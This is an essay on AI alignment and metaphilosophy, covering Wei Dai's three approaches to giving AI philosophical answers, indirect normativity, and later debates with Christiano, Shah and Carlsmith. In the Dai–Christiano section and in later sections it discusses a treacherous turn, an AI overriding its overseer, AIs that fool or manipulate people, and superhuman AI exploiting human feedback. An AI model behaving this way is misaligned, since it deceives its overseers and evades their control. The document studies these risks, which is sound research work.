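The table shows what share of philosophers accepted or leaned towards each answer:

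| Question | Answer | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free will | It is compatible with determinism | 59% | 59% |
| | It exists and is incompatible with determinism | 14% | 19% |
| | It doesn't exist | 12% | 11% |
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | 31% | 39% |
| | Take only the closed box | 21% | 31% |
| Morality | Realism | 56% | 62% |
| | Anti-realism | 28% | 26% |

The other respondents were undecided, didn't know the subject well enough or gave some other answer. The second survey covered a wider group, so a shift of a few points doesn't necessarily mean anyone changed their mind.

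Philosophers' views on free will changed little in the eleven years to 2020. A majority still favoured compatibilism, the view closest to Yudkowsky's, but the rest weren't persuaded. On Newcomb's problem, more philosophers took a side in 2020, but both sides grew by similar amounts. Support for moral realism rose slightly. This is slow progress for someone who expects to need answers within decades. Still, on two of these three questions, most philosophers favour the same position.

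Such a majority may not be a good guide for a machine, because philosophers could agree on a view for reasons other than its truth. *Philosophers on Philosophy*, by Bourget and Chalmers, avoids claiming that majority views are a guide to the truth, since it isn't clear that philosophy tends to converge on it. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich suspected that philosophy courses train students to share their teachers' intuitions, or drive away the ones who don't. If they are right, a survey of professors partly measures the effects of that training and of who stayed in the field.

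Muehlhauser was therefore right that philosophers leave many old questions open, and right to doubt that their training protects them from bias. The best-known early evidence that cultures disagree about simple cases has mostly failed to replicate. His claim that people in AI, statistics and cognitive science do better philosophical work is still untested, because none of these studies compared the fields' philosophical work.

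### Which intuitions to keep

Suppose psychologists could predict every person's judgement about every case, however the cases were ordered or worded, and explain which process in the brain produced it. Someone programming an AI would find this extremely useful, but would still have to decide which judgements the AI should trust.

People tend to judge diverting the trolley more harshly if they have just read about pushing a man off a bridge. Reading about the push may upset them and distort their judgment, or it may make them notice that diverting the trolley also kills someone. The complete theory would describe exactly what happens in their heads, but you would need a view about what matters morally to call it a distortion or an insight.

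The disease puzzle looks easier because its two descriptions are equivalent, so anyone who chooses differently between them has made a mistake. But this shows only that the two choices are inconsistent. You could become consistent by always taking the certain option or by always taking the gamble.

Throwing out unstable judgements wouldn't be enough either. In a post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, Knobe uses moral luck to show that stable intuitions can conflict. Two drivers run the same red light in the same way, but only one hits a pedestrian. Many people feel that the lucky driver deserves fairly little blame, that the unlucky one deserves a lot, and that a difference in luck alone can't affect how much blame someone deserves. Knobe has all three intuitions and says they don't change from one situation to the next, but they can't all be right.

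It might help to find out where each one comes from. If the second turned out to come from anger at the sight of an injured pedestrian, some people would discard it. Others would say that anger is how we recognise a serious wrong. You can settle an argument about an optical illusion by measuring the lines, but here people can only appeal to further judgements about when anger is a good guide. The psychologists' theory would explain those judgements too, but it wouldn't show whether they were correct.

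## 2013: three ways to give an AI answers to philosophical problems

Somebody has to decide which human judgements an AI should trust. In July 2013, Dai's *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* sorted the possible designs by how the AI gets its philosophical answers:

1. Normative AI: the builders solve the philosophical problems themselves and code the answers into the AI.
2. Black-box metaphilosophical AI: the AI uses the minds of human philosophers to solve the problems, and its builders never find out what "doing philosophy" is.
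3. White-box metaphilosophical AI: the builders understand philosophy well enough to write it as an algorithm, and the AI runs it.

Dai asked whether running a happy program twice is twice as good as running it once. The builders of a normative AI would settle this in advance, for example by specifying that identical runs count only once. A black-box AI would work out what human philosophers would conclude. A white-box AI would reason about the question by a method its builders could follow line by line. Dai expected that a real design might mix the three.

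He thought all of them were probably too hard for people now, so he wanted to make people smarter first. Embryo selection and cloning seemed to him like ordinary scientific problems that a government or large charity could pay to solve, and a failed attempt wouldn't end the world. He also worried that work on Friendly AI would bring powerful AI closer and leave less time to make people smarter. One commenter thought that brain implants, brain stimulation or drugs would probably raise human intelligence before anyone built a general AI. AI has since advanced much faster than any of these methods.

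### Writing down what an AI should do

Dai objected that philosophers work slowly and that the builders of a normative AI would have to foresee every problem it might meet, since a list of answers doesn't help with a question that isn't on it.

The builders would also need to put "should" into a form that a machine can use. Three months earlier, in *Normativity and Meta-Philosophy*, Dai (2013) had tried to work out what the word means. He compared someone saying that you should stop making piles of X pebbles because X is Y times Z, a criminal saying that the gang should kill a police informer, and someone saying that you should take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. The pebble example comes from a story by Yudkowsky about creatures who care only about making heaps with a prime number of pebbles, so to them a heap of 15 is wrong.

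Dai suggested that "should" usually means "better according to some shared, motivating standard or procedure of evaluation". The pebble sorters share a standard, and so do the criminals. People who disagree about Newcomb's problem have no agreed standard for decisions, but they share a way of arguing, which is philosophy. Dai admitted that this left his theory unfinished, because he didn't know what philosophy was or whether it was a single thing.

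A reader doubted that the standard has to be shared. It sounds odd to say "This is our custom, but no one does it that way". But moral reformers often tell people that they should do something even though those people would reject any standard that recommends it, and this doesn't sound odd.

Another reader proposed translating "you should do A" as "A increases the value of utility function U". Dai replied that people don't agree on how to write even that in mathematics, and argue about how they should. Adopting a formula too early would end the argument. For example, causal decision theory tells you to consider only what your choice causes, and therefore to take both boxes. If "should" were defined by that theory, the claim that you should take only the closed box would be false by definition, and nobody would have had a reason to look for a better theory, such as Yudkowsky's.

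This is a good reason to leave "should" undefined in a conversation, but a programmer has to define it in code. The word may not even have a definition. Dai had allowed in a comment on *A Defense of Naive Metaethics* that some uses of "ought" may not mean anything.

### A goal that nobody has calculated

With indirect normativity, the builders don't need to know the answers. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Coherent extrapolated volition is one example. Paul Christiano, a researcher who was working with MIRI on mathematical logic, proposed another in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), where he tried to state such a goal precisely.

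Roughly, you imagine a person in a simulated room with a very powerful computer and as much time as they want. They think about what matters, then write down a utility function for the AI to maximize. The room is part of a mathematical definition, so nobody has to run the simulation before switching on the AI.

A machine can pursue such a goal before it has worked out what the goal is. If you tell it to set a dial to the 10³⁰th digit of pi, which nobody has calculated, your instruction already has exactly one right answer. The machine has a reason to look for that answer, and to get an enormous computer first to calculate it.

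Christiano said this was the first precise goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't think he had an adequate way to control an AI. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* later liked the design because it assumes less about the nature of morality than a rival proposal, leaving the person in the room to work that out too.

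Yudkowsky was less impressed. In a 2013 meeting with Muehlhauser and three critics, transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, he said Christiano was asking what a person in a room could think of in a hundred years, and called this "the wrong fundamental question". One of the critics, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, replied that Christiano had only put forward an interesting proposal with many problems.

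Dai objected that nobody could safely test this design on a weak AI, because only a superhuman one could work out what the person in the room would write. It was also unclear what would stop the AI from causing a disaster before it knew its goal. One commenter thought such an AI would probably use the Earth for something else before it understood its goal. He suggested that the definition of the goal should mention the Earth's recent state, so that the AI would have a reason to record that state first.

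### Trying out a weak version

In the comments on *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"*, Christiano asked Dai about some other designs of his own, which don't need a simulated room. In one, the AI answers questions, and in another it learns by reinforcement, trying to earn high ratings. In both, it aims at whatever a human overseer would approve of after careful thought.

Dai thought these designs needed superhuman ability too. A human assistant can guess which philosophical answers you would approve of by imagining themselves in your place, because their philosophical abilities resemble yours. An AI without such abilities would have to build a model of yours from scratch. If you tested a weak version, it might give useless answers that didn't show how safe a strong version would be. If you gave it enough computing power to be useful, a bug might make you lose control of it.

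Christiano replied with a thought experiment in which you are the AI and your overseer is a superintelligent alien with very different values and philosophical views. You couldn't do the alien's philosophy, but you could ask it questions, avoid anything it would find terrible, gather resources for it and leave it in charge of them. Christiano thought you could serve the alien's values nearly as well as your own.

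Dai agreed he would behave well while he was no cleverer than the alien. But the alien might come to trust him and make him much cleverer. As his model of its values became more precise, he might decide he could use the resources better without consulting it. If the model were wrong about one subtle point, the result could be a disaster, and his earlier conduct would not have warned the alien.

Christiano thought somebody would notice the mistake first. The version of the AI just before the dangerous one is nearly as clever, so it can probably see the mistake coming and explain it to the alien. The dangerous version also has a reason to be careful. It wants the alien's approval and can get it by explaining that a bolder plan risks a catastrophe.

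The safeguard fails if Y is also secretly working against the alien. AI safety researchers call this a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get away with it. Christiano admitted that his question-answering design was hard to test, but he saw no reason to expect a treacherous turn from the reinforcement design.

Dai distrusted theoretical arguments about the safety of systems with huge amounts of computing power, though he had no specific failure in mind. He would hesitate to give any black-box design superhuman abilities even if it had passed every test at lower power, and thought only time pressure, such as a race to build AI, could justify doing so. Christiano partly agreed. If there were no hurry, he would have people think about philosophy without any AI, "perhaps for a very very long time". But he asked why black boxes should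 be riskier than normative AI, which has to act correctly in situations nobody foresaw and would resist correction if its builders had made a mistake.

Christiano seems right that you can serve someone without sharing their philosophical abilities. Dai's assumption that an AI would have to model human thought from scratch also looks weaker now that AIs learn from so much human writing. But the alien's assistant succeeds by leaving the hard questions to the alien. Christiano accepted this, and described a black-box AI as a kind of cognitive enhancement for its users, who would still have to do the philosophy themselves.

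An AI that aims at approval may also learn what sways people instead of what they want. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI that is good at predicting what people agree with must know how to fool them. It would know, for example, that more people choose the certain option in the disease puzzle when they read about lives saved. It needs this fact to predict their choices, but it doesn't need to work out what they would want if the wording didn't affect them.

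Steinhardt thought that a good predictor of people would distinguish those who agree after careful thought from those who agree because of an emotional appeal. It might therefore have a concept of what people really want, as one of perhaps a thousand concepts. If he is right, the AI's builders don't have to create the concept, but they do have to find it and connect it to what the AI does.

### A research team inside the goal

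Another commenter on *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* wanted to fill the black box with emulated human researchers. Whole brain emulation, which doesn't exist yet, would copy a person's brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. With it, people could write a program containing an emulated team of philosophers and scientists, and define the AI's goal by what the team eventually concludes. The AI would protect the team from outside dangers, and the team would have plenty of time.

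Dai objected that this AI, too, would need superhuman power before it could run the team and learn its goal. The commenter answered that people could develop emulation themselves and test the two parts separately. "The AI doesn't produce philosophical answers, the box does," he wrote. The team could be checked as any other humans would be. The AI could be tested on simple programs, for instance by defining its goal with a program known to print 7 and seeing whether it works out the 7 and acts on it.

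This deals with much of Dai's objection, because nobody has to test an AI's philosophy. But you could watch the emulated team for only a few years, and it might need to work for thousands. In that time its members could go mad, split into factions or talk each other into a mistake. The commenter left the team to design its own long-term social organisation.

Dai himself had once suggested waiting for emulation. Then somebody argued that people would probably build cruder AIs inspired by the brain before they could copy a brain accurately, so a Friendly AI that waited would come too late. Dai found this fairly convincing. The commenter agreed that waiting was risky, but couldn't see a realistic plan that avoided it.

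### Why Dai leaned towards the white box

Dai thought white-box AI "may be the most promising approach". Few people had tried to solve metaphilosophy, so there was no strong evidence that it was superhumanly difficult. White-box AI would also be easier to test. You could start the algorithm with little computing power, read its philosophical work, and fix any bugs. Then you could slowly add power and see whether the work improved, while the AI was still too weak to outsmart you.

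A trial run works only if you can tell good philosophy from bad. But with a white box, you can also inspect the steps that led to a strange answer, which helps if you would recognise the error.

Dai didn't expect much from the approach. Nobody had made visible progress on metaphilosophy, and there were no clear hints about how to proceed.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

Another commenter doubted that white-box AI was possible. His example was Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, which comes from an argument about how to compare populations of different sizes.

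World A has 10 billion people, each with a wonderful life worth 100 units of welfare. Suppose you could add another 10 billion people with good lives worth 50 each, without affecting anyone in A. This doesn't seem to make the world worse. Now suppose you could redistribute the welfare so that all 20 billion people have 80 each. The total rises from 1,500 billion to 1,600 billion and everyone is equally well off, so this seems to be an improvement. The new world therefore seems better than A. But you can repeat these steps until you reach an immense population whose lives are barely worth living, having agreed at every step that the world wasn't getting worse.

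Most people refuse to believe that the last world is better than A. The commenter pointed out that they reject this conclusion because it feels wrong, without having found a broken rule of logic, and then search for a way to avoid it. A program that checks for consistency could show that you can't accept all the steps and also reject the conclusion, but not which to give up. You could refuse to add the extra people, say that "better than" doesn't carry over from step to step, or accept the conclusion, as some philosophers do.

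The commenter thought that the feeling comes from people's values, and that programmers could write an algorithm to reproduce it only if they already understood those values thoroughly, which doesn't help if the algorithm is supposed to discover them. He believed the same was true in the rest of philosophy. In decision theory, people start with a sense of what it means to win, and in epistemology, with a sense of what kind of truth they care about. If so, white-box AI becomes a mixture of the other two kinds, since the values have to come from answers the builders supply or from human minds.

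### Four kinds of object and sixteen descriptions

To support this, the commenter cited a result by Satosi Watanabe, who studied how people and machines recognise patterns. Watanabe proved that without some preference among descriptions, any two different things are as similar as any other two. He called this the ugly duckling theorem because it implies that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

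Suppose you describe objects by two yes-or-no properties, whether they are blue (otherwise red) and whether they are egg-shaped (otherwise cubes). The four kinds of object are then blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes. A predicate is anything that is true of some of these kinds and false of the rest. "Blue" is a predicate, and so is "red or egg-shaped". You make a predicate by deciding for each kind whether to include it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 predicates, counting the one true of nothing and the one true of everything.

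You might measure how similar two kinds are by counting the predicates that are true of both. If a predicate has to include two particular kinds, you are free to choose only about the other two, so there are always 2 × 2 = 4 such predicates:

| Blue egg and blue cube | Blue egg and red cube |
|---|---|
| Blue | A blue egg or a red cube |
| Blue or egg-shaped | Red or egg-shaped |
| Blue or a cube | Blue or a cube |
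| Any object | Any object |

By this count, a blue egg is no more like a blue cube than a red cube. To get the usual answer, you have to decide that some predicates matter more. If "blue" counts three times as much as any other, the blue egg and the blue cube score 6, and the blue egg and the red cube still score 4.

Which predicates seem simple depends on the language. In English, "blue" seems simple and "a blue egg or a red cube" seems artificial, but another language could have a single word, "matching", for blue eggs and red cubes. Its speakers could describe every object using "blue" and "matching", and would need a longer phrase for "egg-shaped": blue and matching, or red and not matching. To them, a blue egg and a red cube would obviously have something in common. The same is true with more properties. With *n* of them there are 2ⁿ kinds of object, and any two kinds share exactly a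 quarter of all the predicates.

One reader asked whether Solomonoff induction had a similar problem, since the length of a program depends on the language you write it in. It does, but switching languages changes the starting weights only by a limited factor, and enough successful predictions will make up for that.

This suggests a weaker point in the commenter's argument. The theorem shows that you need a preference among descriptions, but that preference can come from the goal of predicting things. If blue objects nearly always contain vanadium and "matching" ones don't, a machine that sorts by colour will make fewer mistakes, and it can discover this without any human values.

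Yudkowsky made much the same distinction in the 2013 conversation. When a belief is wrong, "reality bites back" because predictions fail, but this doesn't happen with a category that depends on values. His example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to remove her feeding tube. He asked whether she was a person, a question you couldn't answer even by predicting everything her body would do.

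The theorem therefore supports the commenter on ethics, where an agent can't use failed predictions to correct a bad choice of categories. It supports him less on questions of knowledge. Decision theory is in between, because nearly any agent wants to achieve its goals, whatever they are. But in Newcomb's problem both sides want the money and still disagree about how to choose well.

Even in ethics, an algorithm could have explicit rules and get its values from people. In Thagard's program, for example, anyone can read the rule for finding the best split, and people supply the weights. The commenter also suggested finding out what each human learning mechanism evolved to do and building machines that make similar inferences. But these machines might copy our mistakes along with our insights.

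### How hard did Yudkowsky think it was?

To explain why others were more hopeful than he was, Dai wrote that Yudkowsky thought these problems "just aren't that hard, relative to his abilities". Some of what Yudkowsky said in the 2013 conversation fits this. He expected only 10 per cent of the work on a Friendly AI to go into the "meta-utility function", the part that determines how the AI works out what to value. The other 90 per cent would go into building the rest of the AI so that this part kept working as the AI improved itself.

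But 10 per cent of an enormous job can still be very hard. In the same conversation, Yudkowsky called getting an AI to learn moral concepts a "very difficult, very deep problem" and said that coherent extrapolated volition was too difficult to do at the time. He also thought that Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, expected Friendly AI to be easier than he did. Karnofsky replied that he considered it almost impossible without better AI tools, and wanted to leave the philosophical problems until people had those tools.

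Yudkowsky didn't boast about his abilities either. When the others asked what he could do that academics couldn't, he said he didn't care whether he had special skills. He had noticed that people who proposed designs for a Friendly AI rarely looked for ways their designs could fail. He said he had gone through about ten ideas before *Creating Friendly AI*, "which was also crap as it turned out". Dai may have been reporting things Yudkowsky said elsewhere. In this conversation, Yudkowsky sounds much more confident that he could spot a bad solution than that he had a good one.

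### Two more possibilities by 2019

By February 2019, Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, had a longer list of ways in which the future could go well. The first three were much the same as before, except that a black-box AI might now learn philosophical reasoning from humans instead of simulating them. Other people had suggested two more, which made him slightly more optimistic:

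- Everyone agrees to stop technological progress after AI but before people settle other star systems. Humans, perhaps with help from AIs, then spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy.
- AIs are corrigible, meaning that they let their users correct them and help them stay in control. Some users care about philosophy. Their AIs keep them safe and secure them a fair share of the universe until they have solved the problems.

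Dai thought something would probably go wrong with each of the five. One reader distrusted any argument that lists a fixed number of ways to succeed, because its author may have failed to imagine others. The same reader noted that quantum electrodynamics makes extremely precise predictions even though physicists never fully repaired its mathematics, so perhaps AI designers could also do well enough without solving every philosophical problem. Dai agreed that people might get lucky, but he didn't want to rely on luck.

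Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about AI safety, was most hopeful about corrigible AI. He thought it might "just work" if enough people in charge cared about these questions. Dai replied that AIs might corrupt those people's values, either by accident or because somebody used them to do so. Even a careful AI could change a person's mind by asking a question. Companies would also compete to give customers what they wanted, so the customers would have to be cautious too. If the AIs obeyed the companies instead, the companies would have enormous power and might be corrupted by it.

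Shah saw most of these as old human problems. People can already corrupt each other's values, and someone who wanted to be more careful could ask a corrigible AI to help. The AI could even help people solve metaphilosophy, so he didn't see why they had to solve it first.

Dai thought metaphilosophy was the wrong problem to leave to an AI. It is itself a philosophical problem, so if people hadn't made progress on it, their AIs might not be much help. AIs could speed up science more safely than philosophy, because experiments would reveal their mistakes. Companies would also have more reason to improve their AIs at technical work, which customers pay for, than at philosophy.

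Shah pointed out that experiments are slow and expensive, while a great deal of philosophical writing is freely available online. He expected AIs to have roughly the same mix of abilities as people, because people would develop them in a similar way. Dai accepted that AIs might become able to do philosophy for reasons nobody understood, as humans had. But he thought it was risky to depend on this, because people who didn't understand philosophical reasoning couldn't tell whether an AI was helping or misleading them. Shah agreed that this was a strong argument.

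## 2019 onward: philosophy described as a kind of computation

In 2013, Dai wanted a white-box AI that would run an explicit algorithm for philosophy, but he had no clear hints about how to write it. By February 2019 he had some ideas about what sort of algorithm it might be. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* gives several overlapping descriptions of philosophy, mostly in terms from computer science. Dai didn't claim that they were a solution. He thought work on the problem had a small chance of a large reward, and that failure would at least give people evidence of how hard it is.

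### Noticing that a case is unfamiliar

People do philosophy when a question confuses them, so Dai asked why they get confused. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs that don't resemble the examples they learned from. A program trained to sort photographs of cats and dogs may confidently classify a toaster as a dog. People sometimes do better because they can notice that a case is unlike anything they know, feel confused, and stop to think.

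Dai's examples come from ethics. One is whether it is worse for one person to be tortured or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. Another is whether insects or learning algorithms deserve moral concern. People formed their moral habits without meeting such cases. According to Dai, philosophy is how people extend those habits in a principled way, while a machine would extend them more or less at random.

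One reader thought that Bayesian updating already explains confusion. Suppose you think a coin is equally likely to always land heads or to have some unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. After 1,000 heads in a row, you put the chance of tails on the next toss at about one in a million. Then the coin lands tails. You now know that it doesn't always land heads, and you put the chance of tails on the next toss at about one in 500. On the reader's account, your confusion is this loss of certainty, and it is useful because it gives you a reason to learn more before you bet.

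Updating works for the coin because you had already thought of every hypothesis you needed. It works less well for the dust specks. You know exactly what happens to everyone in the example, so observing the victims wouldn't help. You need a way to compare the two outcomes, and updating can't give you one unless it was already among your hypotheses.

### Saving philosophy for questions about method

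Dai suspected that people can use philosophy on any problem, but that it is very slow. Someone could spend a lifetime on one philosophical problem without gaining much confidence in an answer, so it makes sense to save philosophy for finding faster methods. People once argued philosophically about individual questions in nature, then used philosophy to work out how to do science. They similarly developed logic for mathematics and decision theory for choices. Dai wanted to use philosophy to find a faster way of doing philosophy itself.

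A commenter doubted that this step would be easier than solving the problems directly. Adding two numbers is easier than specifying an algorithm for addition, and walking is much easier than programming a robot to walk. People might therefore have to solve many problems in decision theory, metaphysics and epistemology before they could automate the work. In the commenter's most hopeful story, philosophers who had solved many such problems would notice that a few techniques kept producing the solutions, such as translating a problem into one of several standard forms. They would also need reasons to expect these techniques to work on new problems.

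Dai answered that people can already do philosophy, though very slowly, just as they can already walk. He added that you can sometimes automate a solution without understanding the problem. If you program an AI with a good decision theory, for example, you don't have to understand every decision it will face. But people developed decision theory by working on particular gambles for centuries, which fits the commenter's account better than Dai's.

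Another commenter compared the plan to passing a hot potato from one hand to the other. You want to understand qualia, so you decide to build an AI to help. To control the AI, you have to specify human values, and to do that you have to take a view on qualia.

### Debates with no fixed length

In mathematics, a proof can settle an argument. Someone presents it and other people check each step, which may take a few more rounds if there are mistakes to repair. Checking a proof is usually much faster than finding one, which can take centuries.

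Some questions take more rounds of argument to settle than others. In chess, you can show that White has mate in one by making the move. To show that White has mate in three, you have to answer every reply Black could make, then every reply to White's next move, but the argument still ends after three moves. Dai suggested that in philosophy no fixed number of rounds may be enough to settle every problem, because people can keep answering one counterargument with another.

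A reader offered an explanation for this. Each step of a proof follows from axioms by rules that everyone has accepted in advance. Philosophers have no such axioms or rules, so any step may face an objection nobody has thought of, and that objection may face another. Another commenter gave the example of defining knowledge as justified true belief, which they thought philosophers had accepted for 2,300 years before Gettier found counterexamples. A programmer who coded that definition in 1960 would have had little warning that it would fail.

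Dai concluded that philosophy must be at least as hard, in computational terms, as any problem it can solve. One reader disagreed, because philosophers only have to find methods and can leave individual problems to others. The person who invented long division didn't have to do every division. This is a good objection where a general method exists, but nobody knows whether one exists for the problems that are still part of philosophy.

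### A machine that may revise its answer

Dai's last description comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, normally writes its answer and stops. Schmidhuber's General Turing Machine can edit what it has written and can run forever. It solves a problem if it makes only a finite number of edits and ends up with the right answer.

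Such a machine can solve the halting problem, which no ordinary program can. To find out whether a target program ever stops, it follows three steps:

1. Write "does not halt".
2. Run the target program one step at a time.
3. If the target stops, change the answer to "halts".

Suppose you give it two programs. P stops at step 5,000, and Q never stops.

| Steps run | Answer for P | Answer for Q |
|---|---|---|
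| 0 | Does not halt | Does not halt |
| 4,999 | Does not halt | Does not halt |
| 5,000 | Halts | Does not halt |
| 1,000,000,000 | Halts | Does not halt |

The machine ends up with the right answer for both programs and changes its answer at most once for each. But through step 4,999 it gives the same answer for both, which is right for Q from the beginning but wrong for the other program. No amount of running will show that the answer for Q is final.

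You can't avoid this by calculating how long to wait. If a program could calculate a long enough waiting time for every target, you could run the target for that long and see whether it had stopped. That would solve the halting problem in the ordinary sense, which is impossible.

The same thing happens with Goldbach's conjecture. Given a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, the machine would immediately write "does not halt". People have checked these numbers up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception, so the machine's answer would still be the same after the program had searched that far. The answer may well be right, but only a proof would show that the machine will never change it.

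Dai thought philosophy was a lot like a computation that keeps revising its answer and never signals that the answer is final. People keep changing their minds as they hear new arguments, and never really know when they have reached the right answer. Pollock's OSCAR also revises its conclusions this way.

However, the comparison assumes that people's views will eventually settle, and philosophers might keep changing their minds forever. Even a machine that can revise its answers can't eventually settle on the right one for every question. For example, no such machine can work out, for every program, whether it stops on all possible inputs.

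Even if their views settled, the final answer might be wrong. A commenter suggested studying language models by looking for the views they settle into, but added that these might be closer to dogma than to philosophy. In the halting example, you can prove that the final answer is right because the machine changes its answer only when the target stops. Nobody has a similar proof about the reasons people change their minds.

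### Three parts of philosophical reasoning

Dai thought that if a revising machine were your only way of solving some important problems, you would try to find out how it worked and build copies. If you couldn't, you would protect the one you had. For philosophical problems, humanity is that machine, and protecting it could mean stopping technological progress, or having AIs take their goals from simulated people who live in a safe virtual environment.

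You might instead train a machine learning system to imitate the machine. Suppose the system is trained only on the machine's answer for P during the first 4,999 steps. It could learn to write "does not halt" and never change it, which would match the machine for all of those steps but be wrong at every step afterward. To do better, the system would have to learn about the part of the machine that is running P, which its training data doesn't include.

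To explain why philosophy might be hard to imitate, Dai divided philosophical reasoning into three parts:

- **A:** proposing new ideas and arguments.
- **B:** evaluating the existing ones.
- **C:** updating a hidden mental state that changes how you do A and B.

For example, suppose a philosopher reads that the order in which cases are presented affects even experts' judgements about them. She starts to give her own judgements less weight, which changes B, and looks for arguments that don't depend on them, which changes A. It might have been impossible to tell from her earlier papers how far this would change her mind.

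Dai thought machine learning might be able to approximate B but would have difficulty with A, because there was too little data on how people come up with new arguments, and with C, because nobody can observe the hidden state. It was therefore tempting to leave out A and C and have a computer search for the arguments that a trained evaluator rates highest.

But a search like this can turn a small error rate into a large one. Suppose the computer generates a million arguments, of which 100 are sound. The evaluator approves every sound argument and wrongly approves one in 1,000 of the others. It then approves 100 sound arguments and about 1,000 unsound ones, so roughly 91 per cent of those it approves are unsound. A search designed to find the highest scores could do even worse, because it would favour arguments that the evaluator overrates.

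Dai mentioned precautions against this and thought the plan had some chance of working. But he couldn't see how anyone could be confident that leaving out A and C wouldn't lead to disaster in the long run, unless they first understood philosophy better.

### What has changed with language models

Dai made this judgement in early 2019, when language models were much weaker. Part A now looks easier, because current models can produce several objections to a theory in seconds. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest post for the research group Forethought, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog rated current models' answers below those of PhD students and professional philosophers but above those of most undergraduates.

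This is one person's impression, not a test result. It suggests that models have learned to produce competent arguments of familiar kinds, but it provides little evidence about whether they can produce the unfamiliar ones that change a debate, and none about part C. A model may change its view during a conversation, but nobody has shown that it does so for the kinds of reasons that should change a philosopher's mind.

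Bentham's Bulldog thought there was perhaps a 60 per cent chance that people could, in principle, build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. Evolution didn't select people for philosophical ability, yet they have some. AI developers could aim for it directly, so they might get more of it. This argument turns Dai's 2010 puzzle into a reason for optimism, but it works only if developers can recognise philosophical ability.

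One plan in the post is a ladder of evaluators. Philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether the philosophers agree with the conclusions. Developers use the grades to improve the AIs, which then grade the next generation. The plan relies on people often being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. For example, a reader can see that Parfit was an excellent philosopher without being able to write his books.

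The gap has to remain at every step. If each new generation has a 95 per cent chance of keeping to good standards, the chance that ten in a row will do so is only about 60 per cent. Fin Moorhouse, who hosts a podcast for Forethought, was sceptical that having AIs grade their successors would work well enough. Bentham's Bulldog conceded that the process might also lead to several different philosophical views, since an ideal Kantian might reason no better or worse than an ideal utilitarian.

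The post's other main plan comes from Carl Shulman, who studies the consequences of advanced AI. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to form beliefs in different ways. One might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, and another might prefer simple theories. The developers would test the AIs on subjects such as mathematics and forecasting, where people can check the answers, then take advice on philosophy from the one that did best.

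This plan would eliminate AIs that reason badly about everything. But two AIs could forecast equally well and still disagree about the Repugnant Conclusion, because no forecast depends on whether a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than a small, happy one. People would also have to decide that success at forecasting qualifies an AI to answer moral questions.

### When several models agree

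A commenter on Dai's 2019 post suggested building many models of philosophical reasoning and comparing their answers. People would also test the models on examples of human reasoning left out of the training data. The models wouldn't have to give identical answers, as long as most of them rated a proposed action as acceptable and not disastrous. The commenter thought that if the models continued to agree as people improved them, this would be a reason to trust them.

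The value of agreement depends on why the models agree. Suppose each of three models has a 10 per cent chance of missing a certain mistake. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it only 0.1 per cent of the time. If they share a blind spot because they learned from the same books, all three may miss it 10 per cent of the time.

Dai objected that the models might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody had discovered yet, so nobody would know to test for them. He thought it would be safer to have excellent philosophers and AI researchers work somewhere protected, with no deadline and good rules for working together. He thought it would be best to understand philosophy at least as well as people understand mathematics and science.

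### Philosophy that humans would endorse

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* in a personal capacity in January 2026. He started from an idea close to Dai's, that people use philosophy to extend their concepts to new cases. He asked, for example, whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no objectively correct way to extend our moral practices to this question, but people may still care a great deal about extending them in their own way, even if they can't describe it. So he wanted AIs to do the sort of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, which he called "human-like".

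He distinguished being able to do such philosophy from being disposed to do it. He expected sufficiently advanced AIs to have the ability, since a superintelligence would know how people reason. The harder problem is getting AIs to reason that way when they act. He thought this was mostly a version of the wider AI safety problem of getting AIs to do good work that people can't easily check.

Carlsmith's main example was manipulation. An advanced AI may be able to predict that a person will give one answer if it describes a choice one way, and the opposite answer if it describes it another way. It can't find out which description is fair just by asking, because it would have to choose how to phrase that question too. Carlsmith thought it could be a catastrophe if AIs systematically manipulated people, and that people don't yet have a good theory of where persuasion ends and manipulation begins.

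Carlsmith didn't think that people had to solve metaphilosophy first, because an AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to see that it shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. People could first build AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue, then use them to work on the harder questions, so the first AIs would need to know much less. But he worried that people might have to address manipulation earlier, because the AIs helping with the research would already be able to manipulate the researchers.

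He suggested training AIs on excellent examples of philosophical reasoning, especially examples from people facing a real, new case. Philosophers could also grade the AIs' work, and researchers could study how the AIs reason when they have time to reflect.

In a comment under Carlsmith's essay, Dai replied that this didn't do enough to address the difficulties. Human feedback is slow and has no trustworthy foundation, and a superhuman AI might find ways to exploit it. He found current methods for supervising AIs smarter than their supervisors underwhelming. An AI could also appear good at philosophy while lacking an important part of it, a danger he had described in 2019 when he worried about leaving out parts of philosophical reasoning that nobody understands.

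Dai also doubted that human philosophy was the right thing to copy, because philosophers disagree so much that many of them must be wrong. He found it unacceptable to train an AI in one tradition, which would impose that tradition on everyone else, or to have it reproduce every tradition or find a compromise, which would include the mistakes. Carlsmith had recognised that different people might endorse different philosophies, and compared this to the question of whose values an AI should have. The comparison seems right, but people don't agree on the answer to that question either.

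### Finding the right concepts

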